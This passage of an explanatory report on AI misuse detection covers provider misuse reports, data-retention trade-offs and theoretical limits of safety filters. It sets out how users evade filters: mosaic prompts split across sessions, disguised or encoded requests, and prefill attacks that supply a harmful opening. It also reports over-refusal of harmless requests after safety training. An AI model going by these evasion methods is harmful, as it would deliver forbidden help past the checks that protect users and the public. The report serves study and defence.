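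Anthropic also reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training. Anthropic says it is highly confident in these attributions, but it competes with the companies it names, and outsiders can't check its conclusions against the full account records.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

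*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger set of users in less detail. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The study doesn't separate requests that a filter stopped from those that investigators found later.

Guru and colleagues summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They also gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact.

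About two-thirds of the users had asked Claude to help develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into, but their accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The score also depends partly on Anthropic's classifiers and on Claude's assessment of each user's skill, so it estimates how dangerous the accounts were rather than measuring the damage they did.

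The number of techniques a user tried was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the score was 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The only user described as reaching the maximum score, a suspected state-sponsored spying group, used 30 techniques, and several low-risk users tried more. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human direction.

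A filter that checks each request separately could detect many of the techniques but would miss how the group combined them. Anthropic has expanded its classifiers and probes to cover techniques common among high-scoring accounts, and it is developing ways to detect long automated sequences.

### How much goes undetected

A misuse report can establish that a certain kind of misuse happens, and often how the provider discovered it. It can't establish how common the misuse is. Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable and novel, and Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse. Neither gives a rate of missed misuse, which would be:

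miss rate = cases missed / (cases missed + cases found)

If a provider finds 800 accounts misusing its model, its miss rate is 11% if it missed another 100 and 91% if it missed another 8,000. It could publish the same report in either case. An increase in reported cases may likewise come from more misuse or from better searching. The tips about Kenya and the Central African Republic suggest that some operations escape Anthropic's own tools, at least for a while.

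OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has similar limits. OpenAI banned a group of accounts behind a romance scam that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, mostly in Indonesia. Investigators found the scam after it was under way, and their main evidence was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI could not verify the scammers' figures.

In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. Without those later requests, the refusal would have looked like a complete success. OpenAI banned the account.

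Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on activity on Gemini and the work of Mandiant, Google's security business, which helps organisations respond to break-ins. Mandiant's work can reveal attacks that used another company's model or that monitoring missed. The report describes the first case in which Google found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw and believed AI had helped to develop the exploit. Google says it may have prevented the planned attack by discovering the exploit first, but it doesn't credit a Gemini filter with stopping it.

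In February, Google (2026) also reported frequent attempts by private organisations around the world to copy its models, and said it had disabled accounts in response. None of these reports includes a miss rate either.

### The conflict with zero data retention

Investigators need stored conversations, which can be extremely sensitive. The requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded to Claude included surveillance data about one person in Chengdu and working passwords for a Russian government database. The people who sent this material probably did not know that Anthropic would receive it. A bank reading about the case might reasonably worry about what its own conversations would reveal.

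Zero data retention agreements remove that worry, but they also remove the records needed to compare an exchange with later ones. Real-time filters still work under these agreements. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service with zero data retention to hide its content.

On June 9, 2026, the day Fable 5 launched, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule on every platform, including other companies' clouds. Customers with zero data retention could keep that arrangement for older models. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it is part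 of a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it.

These precautions did not satisfy many businesses. Privacy rules kept banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Customers also told Anthropic that letting another company hold their data meant notifying their own clients and changing contracts. Some handle material that only certain people may read, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and a reviewer at Anthropic wouldn't qualify.

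Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced on September 1. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, and no one at Anthropic has to review the content.

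The system was in public beta by late November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). In the meantime, Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention on Fable for their internal business applications. Anthropic charges nothing for the safeguards, but customers pay for any cloud storage they use. They must also provide their own staff to review alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

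### When the customer is the one misusing the model

Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose API key has been stolen wants to know immediately, and its staff can tell more easily than Anthropic whether an unusual burst of activity came from a thief or a new project. The same is true when an employee misuses the model without the employer's knowledge.

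If the organisation itself is misusing the model, the alert goes to the people responsible, who can ignore it or learn which activity attracted attention. Anthropic loses the human review that could confirm the misuse. Attribution also becomes harder, because investigators can't freely compare conversations across customers. They might still have payment records and other account information, but these wouldn't show what someone used the model for.

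A reseller is a difficult case even if it is honest. After the bans in the chikungunya case, the platform's users still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. A partner that didn't know what its customers were doing might act on an alert, but one that profited from them would have little reason to.

Anthropic keeps some protection because it decides which organisations are eligible, and the large regulated businesses that asked for the system are probably less likely to run a covert weapons project than an anonymous reseller. Its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers with temporary zero data retention, and it can withdraw that arrangement for misuse. The announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards doesn't include whether Anthropic also receives an alert when a customer receives a flag.

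OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, alerts the provider as well as the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) describes automated checks across related interactions, with the content either held on the customer's systems or encrypted with the customer's keys. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, even if the customer is responsible for the misuse and ignores the alert.

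The drawback is that OpenAI may have to act without reading the conversation. Most flags for rare misuse are likely to be mistaken, and OpenAI can't tell which ones from a category and a severity rating alone. An innocent customer can appeal by sharing the relevant records, but this gives up some of the privacy the system is meant to protect. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals among its challenges in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

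For severe risks, OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's zero data retention on particular models, keep content that its classifiers flag, and have staff read it. It must first notify the customer in writing, which gives anyone misusing the model time to stop or move elsewhere.

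## What outside filters cannot detect

A provider may lack information it needs even with complete records of an account. Outside filters can miss harm for four main reasons. The text may not reveal the user's purpose, harmless-looking parts may add up to a harmful whole, the filter may be unable to interpret something that the model can, and an agent may cause damage without writing anything forbidden. Several papers prove that no filter can completely avoid some of these errors, but none proves that the errors must be common.

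Filters do catch many openly harmful requests. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a model on 520 such requests from a standard test set. The model answered 349 without an outside filter and 2 with one that checked prompts. The filter also blocked 24 safe prompts from another set, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. The prompts were fixed in advance, so the results are weak evidence of how well the filter would stop attackers who rewrite a request until it works.

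### The user's purpose

A historian and a recruiter for a violent group may both ask for a translation of the same extremist pamphlet. If the filter receives only the pamphlet and the instruction, it has to treat both people alike, and better training can't change this because their requests are identical. Suppose that 99 of every 100 people who send a certain request are honest. Blocking the request stops the one dishonest person but also turns away the other 99, while allowing it helps all 100, including the dishonest one.

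An innocent-looking task may also involve harmful material. Chu and colleagues gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts along with ordinary tasks such as summarising or polishing them. When the task was translation, the models produced harmful answers for about half of the texts on average. Telling the models to check for safety substantially reduced harmful answers, but such a check could also turn away a historian, whereas a human translator could ask who wanted the translation and why.

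A chatbot could ask about the user's purpose too, but the user might lie. Isak and Dressman (2026) argue in *Magnet* that a stated purpose is weak evidence because anyone can reword a prompt. They prefer to track what the model has produced. Tracking output makes a false explanation less useful, but it doesn't reveal intent, since a security tester and an intruder may get the same code.

Providers therefore need information from outside the conversation, such as the user's employer or a contract authorising a security test. Ansari points out that identity checks are better suited to companies that rent large computer clusters to train models than to everyday API use. Those companies are few, large and identifiable, while API traffic consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them written by software. Even if a check correctly identifies someone as a qualified chemist, that person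 may still have bad intentions.

### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

A user can divide a forbidden task into permitted pieces, request them in separate conversations and put the answers together. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call these requests mosaic prompts and describe the result as:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

A filter can correctly check every permitted piece of text and still miss the forbidden text they form, because the user may be the only one who knows how the pieces fit together.

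In theory, this problem affects any output filter that allows at least two different answers. A choice between two answers can carry one bit of information, and enough bits can spell out any text. This holds if the model follows elaborate instructions perfectly and no input filter blocks them.

Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that users must know how to assemble the pieces. A model that supplies the letters of the alphabet doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to spell. The danger is greater when the pieces contain the difficult knowledge and are easy to assemble, or when the model also supplies the overall plan.

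#### Measuring what the answers reveal

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much permitted answers help someone work out a forbidden one. If the person's confidence in the correct forbidden answer rises from p₀ to p₁, the leakage is:

L = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

Leakage is 1.98, using natural logarithms, when a person's confidence in the answer rises from 10% to 90%, but only 0.02 when it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%. Although confidence increases ninefold in both cases, only the first increase brings the person close to learning the answer. In the paper's experiments, splitting questions into smaller ones extracted more restricted information than an established jailbreak method and triggered fewer flags.

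The paper then proves a limit on leakage over many questions. Suppose a filter ensures that no answer leaks more than ε on average, without remembering earlier conversations. After k answers, the total satisfies:

L_total ≤ k × ε + D

The term D accounts for connections between the answers and is zero under certain independence conditions. Even when D is zero, the permitted total grows with every question, so a provider that wants a strict limit over many questions must make ε very small.

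One way to achieve this is to answer only some of the time. The filter in the paper returns the real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something harmless, such as a blank:

t = ε / L_max

L_max is the greatest average leakage that any unfiltered answer could cause. If L_max is 1, D is zero, and the provider wants to keep total leakage below 1 over 1,000 questions, ε must be 0.001. The filter can then let the model answer only one question in 1,000, so honest users lose 99.9% of the model's usefulness on any questions the filter covers.

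Glukhov and colleagues prove that every filter with a guarantee against the worst possible user must sacrifice some usefulness. The loss is greatest when honest users want nearly the same knowledge as attackers, as in toxicology, and there is little loss on unrelated subjects. A filter without that guarantee can still stop many real attackers.

#### Linking sessions and accounts

A provider can look for an attack spread across sessions by tracking which parts of it each user has received. Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, does this with a checklist for each user. Experts first divide each known type of attack into its components. After a session, a language model reads the answers and marks which components they contain. Magnet adds any new marks to the user's checklist and flags the user when the checklist covers a large enough share of an attack.

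If an attack has four components, one session's record might be 1000 and another's 0010. Combined, they give 1010, or half the components. Repeated or harmless sessions can't change a 1 back to 0, so an attacker can't hide the pattern by adding ordinary conversations.

In a test with 336 scenarios, judging each session separately caught 44.6% of the misuse, while Magnet caught 75.0%. Magnet's reported scores imply that about 95% of its flags were correct, compared with 96.2% for the session-by-session method. The test set was balanced between attacks and other activity, so a much larger share of the flags would be wrong on a real service. Isak and Dressman tested only two types of harm, and Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have already broken into components. It also assumes that each attacker uses one account.

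*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites an espionage campaign, reported in 2025, in which attackers divided an operation against about thirty targets into innocent-looking tasks for Claude Code. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Their monitor gives each request a suspicion score and converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then groups similar requests from different accounts. When a group accumulates enough weak signs of misuse, a language model examines the most suspicious requests together. Most traffic skips this last step, so the monitor adds negligible delay to about 99% of requests.

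In a simulation with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns, while an ordinary monitor caught 55%. Both wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations, about 30 times the proportion of traffic that Anthropic's finished classifier flags. The first monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a large service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack.

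Brown and colleagues say that their monitor helps with distributed misuse but does not solve it. During two months of testing by six people, the monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of the same idea across accounts.

### Filters weaker than the model

Providers want filters to be fast and cheap, so they usually make them much smaller than the models they protect. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) notes that such filters run too briefly to follow long chains of reasoning or simulate what might happen in the real world. A filter may therefore pass a disguised request that the model can interpret.

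Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to turn this difference in computing power into a theorem. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which conceal a message until someone has done a certain amount of calculation. A well-known version requires a computer to square a number many times, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

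f(n, r) = r^(2ᵗ) mod n

With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, squaring r ten times modulo n gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can reduce the exponent from 1,024 to 4 and get the same result from 2⁴. Real puzzles use an n so large that nobody knows a practical way to factor it, so everyone except the puzzle's maker, who already knows the factors, has to do the squarings one after another.

Ball and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, someone could build a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model could distinguish from the innocent ones. The harmful prompts hide their content in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

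The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter can't inspect the model's internal calculations. Most importantly, it uses a model built to open the puzzles and follow the instructions inside. The theorem therefore rules out a fast filter that protects every possible model, but a company only needs to protect its own, which may not behave this way.

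Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but reply that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial have later caused real losses, including the theft of more than $60 million in a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts. Their updated paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds that the largest Llama Guard has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. The gap in computing power between filter and model is therefore realistic.

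Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result by applying it to every filter-based system. But the article describes a later experiment in which several commercial chatbots' filters let through disguised requests that the models could decode. The weakness exists in practice, although the theorem doesn't establish how often it occurs.

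#### When the answer's consequences are hard to predict

A second theorem by Ball and colleagues covers output filters, including those with more computing time than the model. They construct a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from another model's safe ones. Here, whether an answer is harmful depends on a measure that represents its long-term effects in the world and may take far longer to calculate than either the model or the filter can run.

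One example of harmful output that is hard to detect is a complicated business plan that saves money by subtly steering a company away from certain groups of clients. Someone might have to see the plan in operation to recognise the discrimination. By contrast, an expert may recognise dangerous laboratory instructions just by reading them, and the theorem doesn't imply that such instructions are difficult to detect.

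#### Hidden meanings and the full exchange

Glukhov and colleagues prove a different limit on filters that check only answers. They assume that a model can rewrite any answer in any reversible code and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can read. They also require the filter to treat a coded text exactly like the original. Since any answer might be a coded version of a forbidden one, the filter must either block everything or allow everything.

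Their 2023 paper lists several practical limits to this result. Models make mistakes when they apply complicated codes, and the theorem doesn't cover a filter that also checks the prompt. The model normally has to learn the user's code from the conversation, so an exchange classifier may see both the explanation and the coded answer. This fits Anthropic's finding that judging the two together makes such attacks harder.

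Disguise also tends to make the model less capable, as it did in the two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4. Their test used science questions with four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The model kept about half of its advantage over guessing under one attack and 15% under the other. Dividing a task into plainly worded questions may avoid much of this loss, because the model doesn't have to decode anything.

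#### Reading the model's internal state

A model has to interpret a disguised request before it can follow it. An activation probe can use the resulting calculations, while a separate text filter has to work out the meaning independently. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) makes this case for probes. An output filter that holds text back can still keep the answer from the user, so the paper goes too far in arguing that an attack has already succeeded by the time the filter checks the answer.

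The theorems by Ball and colleagues assume a filter with no access to the model's internals, so they don't apply to probes, but they also don't guarantee that a probe will work. In a test by Cunningham and colleagues on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from jailbreak testers, roughly 1.4% of attacks got past the best probe. The testers had produced these exchanges beforehand, so they couldn't adapt to the probe's mistakes.

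### Harm from an agent's actions

Suppose someone asks an office assistant to email a spreadsheet to a colleague. The assistant attaches everyone's salaries and writes, "Here is the file you asked for." The message contains no forbidden words. A filter could recognise the problem only by checking what is in the file and whether the colleague is allowed to see it.

It can also be hard for a filter to predict what computer code will do. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and delete the user's files if it finds one. To predict whether the program will ever delete anything, a filter has to determine whether the conjecture is true. Glukhov and colleagues connect this difficulty to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. According to the theorem, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's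 behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, extend this reasoning to other rules about a model's output. Assuming that the model can produce any finite text, they prove that a perfect filter exists exactly when the rule is decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes with the right verdict. A rule against certain phrases is decidable because software can search for them. But no procedure can always determine whether a program would ever delete a file, so every filter for a rule against such programs makes infinitely many mistakes.

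A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still be wrong in only a tiny share of the cases that arise in practice. Suppose a finite set of texts makes up 99.9% of everything a model writes. A filter could store the correct verdict for each of these texts and block all others. It would never pass a forbidden output, and it would wrongly block at most 0.1% of outputs. Nobody knows how to compile such a list for a real model, but the example proves that undecidability doesn't force a high average error rate. Real models also have length limits, and for any fixed limit a perfect filter exists in principle.

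A low average error rate does not guarantee safety against attackers, because they look for the exceptions. If α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and λ the minimum damage from such an answer, then:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

The formula doesn't include the filter's accuracy on ordinary conversations, so a provider needs to test the filter against people trying to get past it.

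Amer and colleagues also identify a case where perfect enforcement is possible. Software can monitor a program while it runs and stop any action on a specified list. In the conjecture example, it can block the program's attempt to delete a file without having to solve the mathematics. This works only if the software can detect every action and stop it in time.

Such a monitor can't prevent harm when an ordinary action carries harmful content. Sending an email is usually fine, so banning it altogether would make the office assistant useless. If the monitor has to classify the attached text as harmful or harmless, the original filtering problem returns. A simpler safeguard is to deny the assistant access to the salary file. Glukhov and colleagues recommend such access controls because they restrict what a model can reach even when a filter misclassifies the request.

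Lists of forbidden actions will also be incomplete. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that nobody can specify all harmful aims in advance. It notes that an agent working through a task split into steps often does some damage, such as obtaining passwords, several steps before it completes the main task. A monitor may catch these early steps, but if it waits for proof of the full plan, it could act too late.

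### Comparing the layers of protection

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat filtering as a security problem, in which no single barrier has to stop everything. The table gives rough judgements of how four layers affect six routes to misuse. "Stops" means a layer prevents most attempts. "Hinders" means it catches some attempts, makes them harder or limits later damage. "Cannot reach" means it lacks the necessary information or isn't running.

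| Route to misuse | Refusal training | Real-time classifier | Account monitoring | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful request | **Hinders:** the model declines many requests, but jailbreaks can succeed | **Stops:** a strong classifier blocks most attempts in the subjects it covers | **Hinders:** the provider can ban the user, often after the answer | **Hinders:** a banned user has more trouble returning |
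| Spread-out requests | **Hinders:** the model may decline parts that look harmful alone | **Hinders:** it catches suspicious parts but can miss the whole | **Hinders:** linked sessions reveal some patterns | **Hinders:** opening many accounts becomes harder |
| Stolen account | **Hinders:** the model can refuse the thief's harmful requests | **Hinders:** it blocks restricted content but doesn't know the user has changed | **Hinders:** unusual activity can expose the theft | **Cannot reach:** a sign-up check approved the real owner |
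| Legitimate-looking professional | **Hinders:** refusing dual-use requests also blocks honest experts | **Hinders:** it can restrict the subject but can't determine the purpose | **Hinders:** later activity may contradict the stated purpose | **Hinders:** it exposes false credentials but can't confirm good intentions |
| Agent action | **Hinders:** the model may decline an action it recognises as harmful | **Cannot reach:** a text filter misses harm that the text doesn't contain, though a separate action monitor may stop it | **Hinders:** records can reveal the action, but sometimes too late to undo it | **Cannot reach:** a verified user's agent can still do damage |
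| Locally run model | **Hinders:** refusals come with the weights, but the owner can alter them | **Cannot reach:** the owner can leave it out | **Cannot reach:** the developer receives no record of use | **Cannot reach:** running a downloaded copy requires no account |

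## Completion access and response prefill

Refusal training is the only one of these layers that comes with a downloaded model. How well it works depends partly on whether the model or the user writes the beginning of the answer, and the interface determines whether the user can write it.

### From completion endpoints to chat endpoints

A completion endpoint accepts any text and has the model continue it. The text can stop anywhere, such as halfway through a poem, a table or an answer. A chat endpoint accepts a list of messages instead. The provider's server adds the chat template's markers, and the caller can't choose where the model starts generating.

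Some chat endpoints give back part of this control through response prefill. The caller ends the message list with an unfinished assistant message, and the model continues it. If someone asks for the longest rivers in Europe and supplies "1. The Volga" as the opening, the model will almost certainly continue the numbered list.

OpenAI introduced its Completions interface in June 2020, when a prompt usually had to look like the start of a document that would contain the answer. Someone who wanted a French translation might write three English sentences with their French versions, then add a fourth English sentence for the model to translate. OpenAI added a chat interface in March 2023, and by July chat accounted for 97% of GPT use through the API. The company then labelled the older interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models on it.

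According to Gulf News' *OpenAI is also making the GPT-3.5 Turbo, DALL·E and Whisper APIs generally*, OpenAI argued that chat messages suited many completion tasks as well as conversations. It also said they lowered the risk of prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text it should process for instructions. In a completion prompt, a request to summarise an email and the email itself are part of the same text. A chat interface can put them under different roles, which helps the model tell them apart, though the model can still confuse them.

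OpenAI has since been retiring the models that used the old interface. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for three of them, including babbage-002 and davinci-002, which had replaced the original GPT-3 base models. A newer OpenAI list of upcoming shutdowns starts on December 1, so the September shutdowns have probably happened.

### What completion and prefill are useful for

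Code completion is probably the most familiar use. An editor sends the half-written function up to the cursor, and the programmer wants the next few lines without commentary. A novelist who wants a paragraph continued in the same voice has a similar need. Chat models can do both, but they may comment on the draft first or start it over.

Researchers use completion access to study what training does to a model. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the same text to models with and without safety training and compared the probabilities at every token. An ordinary chat endpoint doesn't allow this, because the researcher can't put a chosen answer in the model's turn. OpenAI recommends GPT-5 mini or GPT-4.1 mini in place of its old completion models, but both are chat models and can't replace a base model in such research. Anyone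 with an open-weight base model can still do the experiment.

Developers often used prefill to control the format of an answer. For example, a program that expects JSON, a structured data format in which an object starts with a curly bracket, may fail if the model begins with a conversational sentence. Anthropic's earlier guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefilling the opening bracket. It also suggested using prefill to keep Claude in character during a long role-play.

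Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, lists other past uses of prefill, such as resuming an interrupted answer and avoiding needless refusals. If a nurse with a legitimate question about overdoses wrote the first words of the reply, a model that would otherwise have declined might answer. Prefill can also get a model to answer someone who means harm.

### Why refusals at the start of an answer are fragile

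At each step, a language model calculates:

P(next token | request, answer so far)

The model takes everything to the right of the bar as given, whoever wrote it.

Refusal training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by changing only the first step. Qi and colleagues explain this by splitting the answer's probability into two factors:

P(harmful answer | request) = P(first token | request) × P(remaining tokens | request, first token)

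In the extreme case, training reduces the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never writes the harmful answer when it starts from the beginning. But if the first token is already in place, only the second factor matters, and the model completes the answer every time.

Real models are less extreme, but Qi and colleagues found the same tendency in two small ones, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B. Given 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

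The team also tried the reverse of a harmful prefill, giving the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, the opening words of a refusal. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words used. In ordinary writing, someone who begins by declining a request seldom goes on to fulfil it, and the base model had already learned this pattern. Safety training could therefore get much of its effect just by making a refusal's opening words likely.

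To find out where training had changed the models, the team used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))

Here p is the probability after safety training and q is the probability before it. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply. If training raises the refusal's probability from 5% to 95%, the divergence is 2.65, using natural logarithms. If training changes nothing, the divergence is 0. Along a set of recorded harmful answers, Qi and colleagues found high divergence at the first few tokens and much lower divergence afterwards, where the safety-trained models behaved much more like the base models.

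Ordinary training methods make this outcome likely. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model receives scores for its own answers. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, training has few chances to penalise what would follow a harmful opening.

As Qi and colleagues prefilled more of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to more than half. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) tested current open-weight models and found them broadly susceptible.

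A model that has started badly can still recover if it returns to a refusal later. Suppose it has the same chance, r, of doing so at each of n later positions. The chance that it recovers at some point is:

P(recovery) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Over ten positions, a model with a 5% chance of refusing at each has a 40% chance of refusing at some point, and a model with a 30% chance at each has a 97% chance. By the third position, the first model has refused 14% of the time and the second 66%, so the second usually writes less harmful text before it stops.

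The chance of recovery may not stay constant, since each harmful sentence can make another one more likely. If the chance starts at 30% but halves at each later position, the overall chance is only 49%, compared with 97% if it stays at 30%. A model that is likely to refuse at the second sentence but not at the tenth therefore gets much less protection than it would if the chance were constant.

### Training models to refuse later in an answer

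As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained on safety recovery examples, each containing a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. Ordinary examples don't show a refusal after a harmful answer has begun. The text reads oddly because the refusal follows with no transition.

The team took the chat version of Llama 2 7B and trained it further to reduce this quantity:

L = α × [−log P(refusal | request, first k tokens of harmful answer)] + (1 − α) × [−log P(usual answer | harmless request)]

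The first term, averaged over 256 safety examples, is small when the model is likely to refuse even after k harmful tokens. The value of k was 0 half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. The second term penalises the model for departing from its original answers to harmless requests. The team set α to 0.2, which gave most of the weight to preserving those answers.

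Before this training, between 42.1% and 57.0% of prefill attempts succeeded, depending on how much of the answer the team supplied. Afterwards, between 2.8% and 4.5% did. On a general test of helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training also helped against two other kinds of attack, though one still succeeded about 18% of the time on the same set of harmful requests.

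Those results come from one small model released in 2023. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tested recovery training on five models against six kinds of jailbreak that rewrite the prompt without prefilling the response. The average attack success rate fell from 10.9% to 2.2% on Llama 3 8B, but only from 47.5% to 39.6% on Gemma 2 9B.

In the retest, Coalson and Hong also gave the models 50 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama 3 8B answered 98% of them before recovery training and 26% afterwards, a drop that the helpfulness test had not shown. The model still answered 96.8% of everyday requests, so a test made up mostly of these would hardly show the drop.

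#### Fail-closed alignment

Coalson and Hong propose a different kind of training. They argue that refusals in current models are fail-open, like an electric lock that opens when the power fails, rather than fail-closed, like one that stays shut. They attribute this to refusals depending too heavily on a single pattern in the model's activations. All six jailbreaks they studied weakened this pattern, by up to 83%.

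One method trains a model in rounds. Each round identifies an internal pattern that produces refusals, blocks it along with any found earlier, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without them. The training also keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model. After ten rounds, the model should have several independent ways to arrive at a refusal.

This seems to have worked as intended for Llama 3 8B. Blocking all ten patterns at once raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0% to only 1%, but raised it to 97% in a version trained with just the latest pattern blocked each time. Across the five models, the six jailbreaks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 11.1% after recovery training. The models also answered more of the harmless requests than models trained with the other methods in the comparison.

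The training had not prepared the models for prefill attacks, which were tested separately. Average attack success fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but results varied widely between models. Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B finished at or below 5.5%, while Llama 3 8B stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%. Without Llama 3 8B, the average would be roughly 6%.

Llama 3 8B had been the most resistant of the five to rewritten prompts, with an average attack success rate of 0.5%. Resistance to rewritten prompts is therefore a poor predictor of resistance to supplied openings. One possible explanation is that every refusal in the fail-closed training data starts at the beginning of the answer. The model may have learned several ways to begin an answer with a refusal, but not how to switch to one partway through. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training aimed specifically at supplied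 openings.

DeepRefusal, an earlier method, combines the two ideas by training the model on supplied openings while blocking a single pattern at random places inside it. Coalson and Hong compared it with their own method, fail-closed training, on IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, again using rewritten prompts. DeepRefusal allowed 0.7% of attacks and fail-closed training allowed 1.9%, but the model trained with DeepRefusal answered only 38% of the harmless requests that sound dangerous, while the one with fail-closed training answered all of them.

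All of these models have between 2 and 14 billion parameters, and none writes out its reasoning before it answers. Reasoning models learn to refuse through different training, so the results may not carry over to them.

#### Measuring suppression deeper in the answer

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) examines whether a training method called Staged-Competence also affects later tokens. It compares the method with standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The paper measures how strongly training suppresses the unsafe text at each position in 200 rejected answers.

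Averaged over three models, suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 with the standard method to 9.0 with Staged-Competence, or 2.7 times as much. The paper attributes the models' better resistance to prefill to this deeper effect, which is plausible because an attack that gets past the opening still meets resistance later. But suppression was measured only on stored answers, and a model can become less likely to write those particular words and still give the same information another way.

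### How Claude's interface stopped accepting prefill

Qi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that hosted models could have the same weakness as downloaded ones, because Anthropic let customers prefill Claude's answers. Anthropic has since removed the feature from Claude models starting with version 4.6 and from Claude Mythos Preview. These models return an error if a request ends with a partly written answer.

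Anthropic's stated reason is that the models have improved. According to its current guide, they now follow instructions well enough that most uses of prefill no longer need it. The guide gives a replacement for each:

| Former use of prefill | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
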